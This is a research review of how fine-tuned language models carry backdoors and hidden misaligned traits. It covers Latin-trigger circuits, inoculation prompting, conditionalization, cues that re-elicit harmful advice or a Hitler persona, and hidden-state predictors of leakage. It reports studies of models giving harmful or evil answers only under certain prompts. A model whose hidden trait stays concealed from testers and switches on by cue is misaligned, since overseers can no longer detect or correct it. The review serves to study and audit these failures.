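A trained trigger can act partly through circuitry the model already uses for the trait. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied three Gaperon models with Latin triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. To find the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger, they copied each head's typical output with the real phrase into runs with a fake one. They also found the ten heads that mattered most for continuing ordinary French or German text. Three to six of the ten heads were the same, depending on the model and language. This gives an overlap (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both sets) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

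Removing the shared heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. In the two larger models, it had no significant effect on French, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of French in the training data. Kulumba and colleagues found that French probes did not detect the trigger's signal through most of Gaperon-8B. The two results are compatible if the signal starts in a form unlike the model's usual representation of French and reaches the usual language components only in late layers. Consistent with this, three of the shared French heads in that model are in its last few layers.

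The backdoor reuses heads that also process ordinary text, so an uncued prompt could activate them and resemble a triggered one internally. Finding those heads active is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor. A cue that only partly activates them might also trigger the behavior if the rest of the prompt activates them a little more. But reuse doesn't imply that the heads behave differently when the trigger is absent. A clean model also needs heads for French, and Lasnier and colleagues compared prompts within each backdoored model, so their results don't measure what the backdoor changed on ordinary text.

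Different backdoors may also share internal mechanisms. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B with the original on triggered prompts. For each of three backdoors, they listed the ten features, out of about 65,000, that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two lists. Amplifying one of these five features on clean prompts made a model with a different backdoor misjudge the sentiment of a text 89% of the time, and made another give unsafe advice 78% of the time. The overlap was weaker for a backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing weights directly.

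This shows that a large enough push can produce the trait on clean prompts. It doesn't show that fine-tuning had already pushed the model in that direction on those prompts, because the researchers selected the features using only triggered prompts. Their detector results give a hint about clean prompts. They trained the detector to tell triggered from clean prompts using one backdoor's features, then applied it to other backdoors. It scored a triggered prompt above a clean one 60% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The features' activations on triggered and clean prompts must therefore overlap considerably, either because the features are partly active without the trigger or because some triggers hardly activate them.

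Li and colleagues found evidence against a single mechanism for all harmful traits. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. A tester who looked for leakage from bad medical advice along the insecure-code direction could easily miss it on every prompt, near the cue or far from it.

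## What does a model trained with an inoculation prompt hold inside when the prompt is absent?

The available measurements suggest that an inoculated model often keeps the trait in an inactive form. Without the prompt, its activations have so far shown little sign of leaning toward the trait more than its answers do. But few researchers have studied the internals of such models, and the results depend heavily on the control they use.

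The trait mostly disappears without the inoculation prompt, and it is not obvious why. Unlike the whale model's training data, the data for plain inoculation prompting contain no ordinary answers to uncued prompts, so nothing penalizes a constant shift toward the trait.

### Two accounts of inoculation

Tan and colleagues suggest that the model learns little from the bad examples because the prompt already makes them likely. If a model gives a bad answer probability p, one training example raises the log-odds of that answer in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.01 without a prompt, this factor is 0.99. If a request for bad answers raises p to 0.9, the factor falls to 0.1, and the weights change much less.

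Several results support this account. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a prompt stating that the model's code often contains a subtle error. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment, but a nearly identical prompt that did not mention the error failed to do so. They also taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish whenever its system prompt was "You are Bob." When they then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers, the Bob prompt inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish. A similar prompt about Alice, whom the model associated with capital letters, worked less well. Anthropic reports that prompts that elicit a behavior more strongly before training inoculate against it better, with some exceptions in a model that had not learned to follow instructions.

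On the other account, the model learns the trait in full but ties it to the prompt. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke call this conditionalization. It can happen even when every training example includes the prompt. Suppose an activation has one entry that is always 1 and another that is 3 when the prompt is present and 0 otherwise. The model shows the trait at full strength in training when the weights (a, b) on these entries satisfy a + 3b = 1. Gradient descent from (0, 0) moves along (1, 3) and stops at (0.1, 0.3). The trait then has full strength with the prompt and a tenth of that without it. If the prompt were less prominent, with an entry of 1 instead of 3, the weights would be (0.5, 0.5) and the trait would keep half its strength without the prompt.

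Both accounts predict mostly ordinary answers without the prompt, and both processes could operate in the same model. But if the prompt works by explaining the data, training with an irrelevant prompt should not help. And if the model has learned the trait and tied it to the prompt, restoring the prompt should bring out more of the trait than the same prompt does in a model without this training.

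### Conditionalization as a confound

Riché and Warncke tested irrelevant prompts in seven setups from the two original papers on inoculation. In one, they trained a model on playful answers in French and tried to keep only the French. Training with a fixed request for playfulness suppressed both traits. With thousands of rephrasings of the request instead, most of the French came back and playfulness rose only slightly. Irrelevant prompts also suppressed some traits in this setup, and some moderately reduced emergent misalignment in other setups. Even replacing one bland system prompt with another between training and testing made misalignment less common.

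A low rate of misaligned answers without the prompt is therefore poor evidence that the prompt explained the data, because part of the drop can come from testing the model in a context unlike its training. Riché and Warncke don't think this accounts for all of inoculation, but they could not determine how much it accounts for. In the setup with capitalized Spanish, irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait. Rephrasing is also an imperfect test, because in most setups it brought back the unwanted trait along with the wanted one.

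### Six versions of one model

An inoculated model's answers alone can't show how much of the trait it has learned. In a 2026 forum post, a researcher describes trying to measure this from the activations of six versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Four were fine-tuned on the same bad medical advice with different system prompts, one was fine-tuned on correct medical advice, and one was not fine-tuned.

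To find a direction for misalignment, the researcher took the average activation at layer 24 of the model trained on bad advice without a prompt and subtracted the untrained model's average. Removing this direction from the misaligned model's activations reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9% and made its answers slightly more coherent. Removing a random direction of the same size reduced the rate only to 21.1%. About 17 points of the 21-point drop are therefore specific to this direction, which is good evidence that the misaligned model uses it.

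The table gives the results without any of the training prompts. The misalignment rates are for 41 questions unrelated to medicine. The last column gives each model's position along the direction,

s = (a_mis − a) / (a_mis − a_base),

where a is the model's average projection, a_mis is the misaligned model's and a_base is the untrained model's.

| Training data | System prompt in training | Misaligned answers | Position (0 = misaligned model, 1 = untrained) |
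|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | none | 37.4% | 0 |
| Bad advice | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% | 0.71 |
| Bad advice | three neutral facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." | 14.3% | 0.59 |
| Bad advice | 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious prompt | 16.7% | 0.51 |
| Correct advice | none | 4.0% | 0.39 |
| No fine-tuning | none | 3.7% | 1 |

The standard malicious prompt brought misalignment down to the untrained model's level. The neutral facts and the paraphrases each removed more than half of the misalignment. All three models also scored about as well as the untrained one on a general knowledge test, so a loss of ability doesn't explain their lower misalignment. Inoculation doesn't always work this well. In models trained on different data, Dubiński and colleagues found 6% misaligned answers with inoculation and 11% without it.

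### The medical-advice control

The inoculated model's position of 0.71 is weak evidence of hidden leakage, because training on correct advice moved a model's activations even further toward the misaligned model's. The inoculated model's activations have moved 29% of the way, compared with 61% for the model trained on correct advice. The inoculated model's answers are as clean as the untrained model's, and the answers of the model trained on correct advice are clean too.

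This is probably because the direction mixes two changes. The misaligned model learned both to give harmful answers and to reproduce the style and content of a medical dataset, and subtracting the untrained model's activations leaves both changes in the direction. Suppose training on bad advice shifts activations by (0.78, 0.62), where the first entry is the medical part, the second is misalignment, and the vector's length is about one. A model that learned only the medical part would shift by (0.78, 0), and its projection on the direction would be 0.78 × 0.78, or about 0.61, the same as the correct-advice model's.

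The inoculated model's projection of 0.29 could come from a shift of (0.37, 0), which is entirely medical, or from a shift of (0, 0.47), which is entirely misalignment. Subtracting the correct-advice model's activations when constructing the direction would have separated the two better.

The researcher instead changed the scale so that the harmless control, the correct-advice model, is at 1. Using unrounded values, the inoculated model is then at 0.714/0.388 = 1.84. The model trained with neutral facts is at 1.52, and the one trained with paraphrases is at 1.32. All three are farther from the misaligned model than the control is, so the measurement provides no evidence of leakage.

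It doesn't rule out leakage either. The correct-advice model was trained without a system prompt, so nothing in its training tied what it learned about medicine to a prompt. An inoculated model may tie its medical learning to the prompt, along with everything else it learned. Subtracting the correct-advice model as a control would then remove a medical shift that the inoculated model doesn't have, which could hide a real shift toward misalignment. A better control would be trained on correct advice with the malicious prompt and tested without it.

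Kosaraju and Muramalla (2025) used a control like this in an MIT class project, *Does Inoculation Prompting Remove or Mask Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on secure or insecure code, with or without an inoculation prompt that asked for insecure code. Then they measured how far each model's activations on neutral prompts had moved along a direction for malicious characters.

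| Training data | Shift without inoculation | Shift with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | −2.9 | −10.5 |
| Insecure code | −1.2 | −11.8 |

The inoculated insecure-code model moved far away from the malicious direction, but the secure-code model moved almost as far when trained with the same prompt, though its data contained nothing harmful. Most of the movement therefore comes from training with the prompt, not from a defense against the insecure code. The effect of the insecure code itself is the difference between the rows, which is +1.7 without inoculation and −1.3 with it. There is also no sign of a hidden shift toward the trait in this test, though it is weak evidence from one small model.

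The shift away from the malicious direction didn't make the models safer. Requests designed to get around a model's safety training succeeded 98.0% of the time with the inoculated insecure-code model and 96.7% with the uninoculated one. With the secure-code models, inoculation raised the rate from 86.7% to 97.3%.

### Restoring the prompt

In the six-model study, the researcher then restored each model's training prompt and repeated the activation measurement. Any system prompt shifts activations a little, so each comparison used a reference model with the same prompt. On the scale where the correct-advice model is at 1, the three suppressed models were now at 0.50 to 0.53, having moved about halfway back to the misaligned model. The researcher concludes that most of the apparent removal was the trait being switched off.

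The models' medical answers support this. A judge model scored answers to new medical questions from 0 to 1 on how closely they resembled the bad advice in the training data.

| System prompt in training | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.765 | – |
| Malicious prompt | 0.048 | 0.787 |
| Neutral facts | 0.473 | 0.772 |
| Paraphrases | 0.292 | 0.762 |

Without its prompt, the inoculated model seems to have learned nothing from the bad advice. With the prompt, it gives advice at least as bad as the model trained without one. This result alone is ambiguous, because a malicious prompt may make any model give bad medical advice. But a sentence about mosquitoes in Iceland is unlikely to do that, and it also raised the score of a model trained with it to the level of the model trained without a prompt. The model trained with the mosquito sentence must have learned the bad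 advice in full and made its use depend partly on that sentence.

For broad misalignment, the researcher also gave the same prompts to the untrained model. On a set of eight questions, the inoculated model gave no misaligned answers without its malicious prompt and 36.8% with it. The untrained model gave 39.7% misaligned answers with that prompt, so the inoculated model's 36.8% is not evidence that training had hidden a trait. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise, from 1.2% to 48.1%, in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. How much of that rise comes from training also depends on the untrained model's rate.

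By contrast, the model trained with neutral facts had a misalignment rate that rose from 0.4% to 22.6% when one of those facts was in the system prompt. The untrained model's rate with the same fact was 0.2%, so training had turned the fact into a trigger. Other factual statements that the model had never seen in training also triggered misalignment. An ordinary system prompt could contain such a statement by accident, so the neutral training prompt created a risk here, even though it may seem safer than one that asks for malice.

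The study also tested the two accounts more directly. If a malicious prompt explains the data and a neutral one only gates the trait, then of two models with equally clean answers, the one trained with the malicious prompt should have less of the trait in its activations. After adjusting for how clean the answers were, the researcher found almost no difference on the 41 questions. The estimated effect of the prompt's meaning was 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.024. This favors gating for both kinds of prompt, but the test is weaker than the narrow interval suggests because it used only three kinds of training prompt and a direction that also reflects medical fine-tuning.

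The researcher planned that test and the behavioral comparison with the untrained model in advance, but added the activation measurement with the prompt restored and the test of new facts after seeing data. Another planned test was meant to measure how much steering along the misalignment direction it took to make each model misaligned, since a model with a hidden trait should need less. It failed because the suppressed models became incoherent before they reached 50% misaligned answers. All the results come from one 14-billion-parameter model, one dataset and one set of training settings.

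### What the prompt changes during training

Another way to compare the accounts is to examine how the prompt changes learning. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shifting the Gradient*, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a dataset of openly evil answers. They compared inoculation with preventative steering, in which the developer adds a trait's direction to the activations during training but not afterwards.

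They found a direction v for evil by subtracting the model's average activation on neutral answers from its average on evil ones. Then they measured

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v),

where L is the loss, h is an activation in the residual stream, and −∂L/∂h is the direction in which a small change to h would reduce the loss fastest. A positive C means that training pushes toward evil along v, and a negative C means that it pushes away.

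| Added during training | C before training starts | Loss on evil examples before training | Evil score after training, 0 to 100 | Projection on v after training, relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0122 | 3.70 | 91.7 | +5.7 |
| Evil prompts | 0.0023 | 3.36 | 31.6 | +2.2 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 | 3.83 | about 87 | – |
| Steering toward evil | −0.0214 | 3.97 | 33.3 | −7.0 |

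The evil prompts lowered the loss and brought the push toward evil close to zero, as the explaining account predicts. Neutral prompts did neither and gave almost no protection. Steering reversed the push because it supplied more of the evil direction than was needed to fit the examples.

The push along v disappears under inoculation, but its absence can't be what protects the model. Grant and colleagues deleted that part of the gradient throughout one epoch of training (one pass through the data). Without any defense, the deletion lowered the evil score only from 90.0 to 89.6. With inoculation, it changed the score only from 1.2 to 1.1. The model can evidently learn to be evil through changes in other directions, just as Minder and colleagues' false-fact models still acquired a trace when the researchers blocked the directions in which they expected it. The direction v still matters, because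 forcing the push to point away from evil did prevent the trait, with a score of 0.5.

In projections measured after training, without the prompt, the inoculated model had 39% of the undefended model's shift toward evil (2.2 out of 5.7) and 34% of its evil score. Its internal shift and its visible behavior were smaller by similar proportions, so there is no sign that a large part of the trait remains hidden. But this comparison may be unreliable, because the steered model's activations had moved well away from evil while its answers were still about as evil as the inoculated model's. Neither projection has a control trained on harmless answers.

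### Why a prompt can gate more than it describes

Grant and colleagues also found effects that are hard to reconcile with the explaining account. They rewrote all the evil answers in capital letters and trained the model again, using either one fixed evil prompt or several prompts chosen at random for each example. None of the prompts mentioned capitals.

| Evil prompts used in training | Evil score | Capital letters in answers |
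|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| One | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Three | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Ten | 81.4 | 97.3% |

After training with one fixed prompt that asked for evil, the model stopped both giving evil answers and using capitals when the prompt was absent. A request for evil does not make capital letters any less surprising, so the model probably tied both habits to the prompt. A single prompt asking only for capitals also cut the evil score to 18% of its level after training without inoculation.

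Using more prompts made the gate weaker. This fits the toy calculation, in which a less prominent cue leaves more of the trait in place when the cue is absent. Paraphrasing had the same effect in the six-model study, where 16.7% of answers were misaligned after training with 2,500 versions of the malicious prompt, compared with 3.6% after training with a single version. A developer who wants to keep a useful habit from the same data therefore faces a trade-off, since varying the prompt preserves more of both the useful habit and the unwanted one.

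But a fixed prompt wasn't enough, since neutral instructions and random facts left at least 92% of the evil score under every training procedure Grant and colleagues tried with the capitalized data. They suggest that a prompt that explains part of what the data teach also keeps the model from learning most of the rest. On that view, the two accounts describe parts of one process, in which the model ties other habits to the prompt only after the prompt has explained part of the data.

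This doesn't explain why the neutral facts worked in the six-model study. Perhaps a gate works better on side effects of training than on the behavior in the examples. Broad misalignment was a side effect of the medical data, whereas Grant and colleagues trained directly on evil answers. The six-model results fit this idea, since the neutral facts removed 69% of the rise in broad misalignment but only about 41% of the rise in bad medical advice. However, Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string did not reduce emergent misalignment from insecure code, even though that misalignment was also a side effect.

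The standard system prompt can also become part of the cue. Grant and colleagues used the same short system prompt in training and testing, and added the inoculation prompts to the user's message. Under a different system prompt, the inoculated model's evil score fell from 31.6 to 1.2, while the undefended model's fell by only about 7 points. Most of the trait that remained after inoculation therefore depended on the system prompt used in training, and a test under the second prompt would have missed it.

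### A prompt with no meaning of its own

It is hard to show that training tied a trait to an English prompt, because the prompt may bring out the trait even in an untrained model. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, largely avoid this problem by using a new token that users cannot type. They first train the token to stand for an unwanted trait while keeping the rest of the model fixed, then use it as the entire inoculation prompt. Half of their training examples are clean answers without the token, so the resulting model is closer to a backdoored model than one trained with plain inoculation is.

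Researchers tested how strongly three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters preferred reckless advice to safe advice on the same request. They subtracted the log-probability of the safe answer from that of the reckless one, measured in nats (natural-log units). Before fine-tuning, an English request for dangerous advice raised this difference by 4 to 14 nats, while the new token raised it by 0.6 to 1.6 nats in Qwen and not at all in Gemma. After fine-tuning, the token raised it by 32 to 72 nats across the three models. For a 100-token answer, an increase of 32 nats would make each token, on average, about 1.4 times as likely relative to the tokens of the safe answer. The models must have learned most of this preference during fine-tuning, so the result is some of the clearest evidence that inoculation can leave a trait in a model that the prompt then brings out.

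Without the token, the fine-tuned models' preference for reckless answers was 12 to 75 nats lower than the original models', presumably because the clean examples had shifted their output probabilities away from the trait. A tester who checked only for a hidden rise in this preference would find a drop, even though the trait was still there.

Training with an inoculation token doesn't always make the trait depend on that token. Africa and Holmes also trained Qwen on conversations in which the assistant agrees with the user's answer to a math problem. Without the token, the inoculated model still agreed with 27.4% of wrong answers, compared with 29.8% for a model trained without inoculation.

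They also measured how far activations at the start of an answer moved along the original model's direction for recklessness without a system prompt. They compared six training methods on sports and finance advice in each of the three models. Methods that produced a larger shift tended to give more dangerous uncued answers, with rank correlations from 0.49 to 0.94. With six methods per comparison, a correlation of 0.49 could easily be chance, but the correlation was positive in all six comparisons. The internal shift in these models therefore mostly accompanied visible leakage, which a tester could also have found by reading enough answers.

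## Can hidden states tell which prompts will bring the trait back?

Hidden states can predict to some extent which prompts will bring the trait back. In two small inoculated models, the prompts that brought back a suppressed trait tended to be those that produced activations similar to the ones from training. But the researchers tested only 38 hand-picked prompts, some of which would bring out the trait in an untrained model too. A predictor would be useful because a prompt's wording is a poor guide to its effect.

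### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues call misalignment conditional when it appears only with prompts that share some feature with the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When a system prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with 20% insecure code in the data, and 25.0% with 90%. The instruction is harmless, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it.

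Code looks very different from conversation, so format was an easy cue to learn. The researchers also built a dataset of recipes in which only the subject differed. The recipes for fish or seafood contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves. After training on data with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less cleanly, giving some misaligned answers to questions that did not mention the sea even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

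A cue can also be something users often write. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad security advice mixed with ordinary conversations. The model seemed aligned until they added "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" to the questions.

Further training on harmless data removes most of this misalignment, but perhaps not all. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. They sampled 100 answers per question from each of three training runs, so this is at most about ten answers, all from two of the eight questions.

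### Prompts that mean the opposite

Inoculated models can respond to more unusual cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, along with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When the researchers asked the trained model its name and requested the same format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

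They then repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Tested without that prompt, seven of the ten resulting models gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers. With it, the models that inoculation had worked on gave his name almost every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, although it means the opposite. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but made others give the name 90% of the time.

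In the uninoculated models, the request to be funny raised the rate of the trait from 31% to 69%, so its effect doesn't depend on inoculation. But the inoculation prompt lowered the rate to zero in these models, so the near-100% rate it produced in the inoculated models must come from its use in their training.

Another inoculation prompt asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" stopped the prompt from bringing back the persona. A version with quite different wording, which asked for the manner of "a notable figure from the 20th century", did bring it back. Ranking these variants by how much wording they shared with the original prompt would have put them in the wrong order.

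Other groups have studied which kinds of resemblance to the inoculation prompt bring the trait back. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three inoculated models with prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. Some negated the inoculation prompt, while others copied its sentence structure, reused its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. For example, a model trained with "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" was tested with the similarly structured "You give thorough safe sports advice". All four kinds of prompt sometimes raised the trait above its rate in the untrained model. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that matching structure caused the most leakage in its harmful-advice experiments, which used a modified form of inoculation. In another of its experiments, the average score for writing in capital letters was 90.6 out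 of 100 with the exact inoculation prompt, but only 14.0 with other direct requests for capitals.

The form of a request also matters when there is no inoculation prompt. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that the spread of misalignment depended more on whether two prompts set similar tasks, such as tutoring, than on whether they had similar subjects. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful training data so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code. Training on the code version produced about half as much misalignment on ordinary questions as training on the advice version.

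*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found likely cues by asking the models for synonyms of a new token that marked a quarantined environment in their training prompts. A system prompt mentioning quarantine mode raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, while prompts about a simulation and a sandbox raised it to 0.43 and 0.38. This suggests that it may help to look for prompts that the model treats as similar, rather than ones that look similar to a person.

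### Training that leaves weaker cues

Conditional misalignment is often weaker when a model trains on answers it wrote itself (on-policy training). Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt that asked models to answer trivia questions with obvious lies. They then fine-tuned each model on its own lies or on another model's, keeping the prompt in place. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to the eight open-ended questions when the researchers restored the prompt.

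| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

This fits the idea that inoculation works by making the training answers less surprising. The researchers tested it by ranking lies from five models by the probability that the model being trained assigned to them. With the inoculation prompt restored, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the least surprising lies and 8.7% of the time after training on the second most surprising set. In Qwen3-32B, the same change raised the rate from 2.7% to 15.8%.

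DeepSeek-V3.1's rate also fell, from 18.4% to 3.1%, when the training answers included written reasoning, though most of that drop may have other causes. The rate was 6.3% after training on the same answers with the reasoning removed, and these answers were longer than the ones that led to the 18.4% rate. In Qwen3-32B, training with reasoning did not help, and the rate was 17.0%.

Another approach uses no prompt. Riché and colleagues first train a small set of added weights to produce the unwanted trait, attach them while the model learns its main task, then discard them. In its basic form, this method created no unexpected triggers in the three models where inoculation prompts had done so. An automated search for prompts that elicit harm also found none that raised misalignment clearly above the untrained model's level. The search covered only 20 conversations per model, so it is weak evidence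 that no triggers exist.

### Comparing a prompt with the training examples

Kwon and colleagues tested whether activations can predict how strongly a prompt will bring a trait back. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five datasets of harmful advice about medicine, finance, extreme sports, law and security. Every training example had the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They then tested each model with 18 system prompts, including the original, an empty one, "You give bad advice" and "You write secure code".

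Six of the 18 prompts, counting the original, openly ask for something harmful. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions and counted the misaligned ones.

The researchers ran a similar experiment with a harmless trait. They trained the models on math solutions written in capital letters and in French, German, Italian or Spanish, with the prompt "You always capitalize your responses." They then tried 20 system prompts on 400 new questions and counted the answers that were mostly in capitals.

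To predict these rates, they recorded the model's hidden state, meaning its activation at a chosen layer, at the last token before the answer. By that point the model has processed the system prompt and the question but has not yet written anything. They compared this state with the average state at the same position across all the inoculated training examples. For a system prompt t, the score is

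a(t) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q cos(h(q, t), μ),

where h(q, t) is the hidden state for question q under prompt t, μ is the average over the training examples, and Q is a set of questions separate from those used to measure behavior.

Suppose μ is (4, 3). A prompt that produces the state (3, 1) has a cosine of 15/(5 × 3.16), or about 0.95, and one that produces (1, 3) has a cosine of about 0.82. The first prompt should therefore bring back more of the trait. Only the order of the scores matters, because the activations in a model can all point in much the same direction. Li and colleagues found that in one layer of Gemma 3, the cosines with the training average all lay between 0.95 and 0.99.

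For comparison, Kwon and colleagues used a separate model to measure how similar each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how often the trait returned. A correlation of 1 would mean that the prompts fell in the same order on both.

| Trait | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
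| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Hidden states predicted the trait's return better in all four cases. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the training average with the model's state on the same question under the inoculation prompt.

### How much the choice of layer and prompts matters

Kwon and colleagues compared the model's layers and chose the one with the highest correlation. This favors hidden states, because the text measure had no such choice. With 18 prompts, the rank correlation of a useless predictor has a standard deviation of about 1/√17, or 0.24. The best of 28 independent useless predictors, one for each layer of the 7B model, would typically reach about 0.5. Neighboring layers are far from independent, so the real figure should be lower. Picking the best layer therefore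 can't explain a correlation of 0.89, but it could account for some of the lead over text similarity, especially in the 14B model's misalignment results.

The choice of prompts probably matters more for capital letters. Twelve of the 20 prompts ask for the style of a public announcement, such as a herald's or a town crier's, and three ask the model not to write in capitals. "Write like a royal herald" seems more likely to produce capitals than "Do not write in uppercase", even though the second is closer in subject to the inoculation prompt. Text similarity was therefore unlikely to do well on this list. It did reasonably well on the misalignment prompts, which are a fairer comparison.

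### What an untrained model would do

Some prompts bring out misalignment even in a model with no harmful training, as the "malicious" prompt did in the six-model study, *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment*. Kwon and colleagues show the untrained 7B model's rates for some prompts, but they don't subtract those rates from the inoculated models' rates before calculating the correlations. Part of the correlation could therefore arise because requests for harm resemble one another inside any model and tend to produce harmful answers.

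The same problem affects how *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, by Riché and Warncke, defines a conditionalized trait. A trait counts as conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is much stronger with that pattern than with varied prompts that lack it. A model could meet this definition with the "malicious" prompt even if fine-tuning had no effect on its misalignment. A stricter test would check whether hidden-state similarity predicts the rise over the untrained model's rate, and whether it still does so when the prompts that request harm are excluded.

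Li and colleagues provide some evidence that similarity can predict an effect of training. A prompt's closeness to the training data predicted harmful answers from their fine-tuned models. When they instead told four original models to be evil, the correlations between distance and harm ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, with no consistent relationship, so the pattern came from fine-tuning. But measuring closeness required only the original model, so a successful prediction doesn't show that fine-tuning changed how the model represents the prompt.

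### Small changes in wording

An auditor can suspect that "You give bad advice" is risky without measuring hidden states. Predicting which of several harmless-looking prompts will bring back the trait would be more useful, but hidden-state similarity may be much worse at this.

Li and colleagues tested how small changes to questions affected emergently misaligned models that had not been inoculated. They added random tokens to the end of eight questions, making 200 versions, and sampled 30 answers to each. The meaning barely changed, but the harm scores for versions of the same question differed by 50 to 75 points out of 100 on average. Distance from the training data hardly predicted these differences, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12 in three models. For paraphrases, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to +0.07.

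A direction fitted to the models' harm scores on other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. The activations therefore contain some information about which wording is risky, but closeness to the training average misses most of it. Fitting this direction required hundreds of prompts with known harm scores, so a tester would first have to produce some of the behavior. Kwon and colleagues varied the system prompt rather than the question. Their measure might work better on paraphrases, but their list contains too few close paraphrases to tell.

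The measure of closeness can also change the result. When Li and colleagues used straight-line distance instead of the cosine, the correlation for Gemma 3 trained on insecure code changed sign. Activations in that layer differed mainly in length, and longer activations happened to go with more harmful answers.

### A map of cues, not a measure of leakage

Kwon and colleagues note that their results are correlational. A prompt might bring the model close to its training state but bring back the trait for some other reason. Steering a harmless prompt's activation toward μ, with a random shift as a control, would test whether the state itself brings back the trait.

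Even without a causal explanation, the measure could help a developer choose which prompts to test. It takes only one pass through the model per question, whereas Kwon and colleagues sampled 400 answers to measure each prompt's misalignment rate in each model. But the developer needs the inoculation prompt and the training examples to calculate μ, so an outside auditor who suspects a hidden trait but doesn't know its cue has nothing to compare new prompts with.

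The measure also can't show whether fine-tuning moved uncued activations toward the trait, because it only compares prompts within one fine-tuned model. It can show that the state under an empty system prompt is farther from μ than the state under "You give bad advice", but a model whose uncued activations had not moved toward the trait could produce the same ranking of prompts. Detecting a shift would require the same measurement in the original model and in a matched control.

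## Do hidden shifts foretell the effects of further training and attempted removal?

Internal measurements can show that training data is pushing a model toward a trait before ordinary tests detect it. They are less useful for predicting whether an attempt to remove the trait will succeed. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that learned a trait without a cue. Two studies used models with triggers, but neither shows that a hidden shift on uncued prompts predicts the effects of later training.

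### A feature that rises before misalignment appears

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied how GPT-4o changes internally when fine-tuned on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe middle-layer activations with 2.1 million features, then steered along each of the features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations made them less misaligned.

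They then trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. The models began giving misaligned answers to 44 test prompts once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5% bad answers, when the models still gave no misaligned answers to the test prompts.

This is a warning about the data more than about the model. The experiment compared separately trained models, so it shows that a larger share of the same bad data causes misalignment, but not that the 5% model would become misaligned with more training. A model that scores zero may also still give misaligned answers at a low rate, or only on cue, like Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o models.

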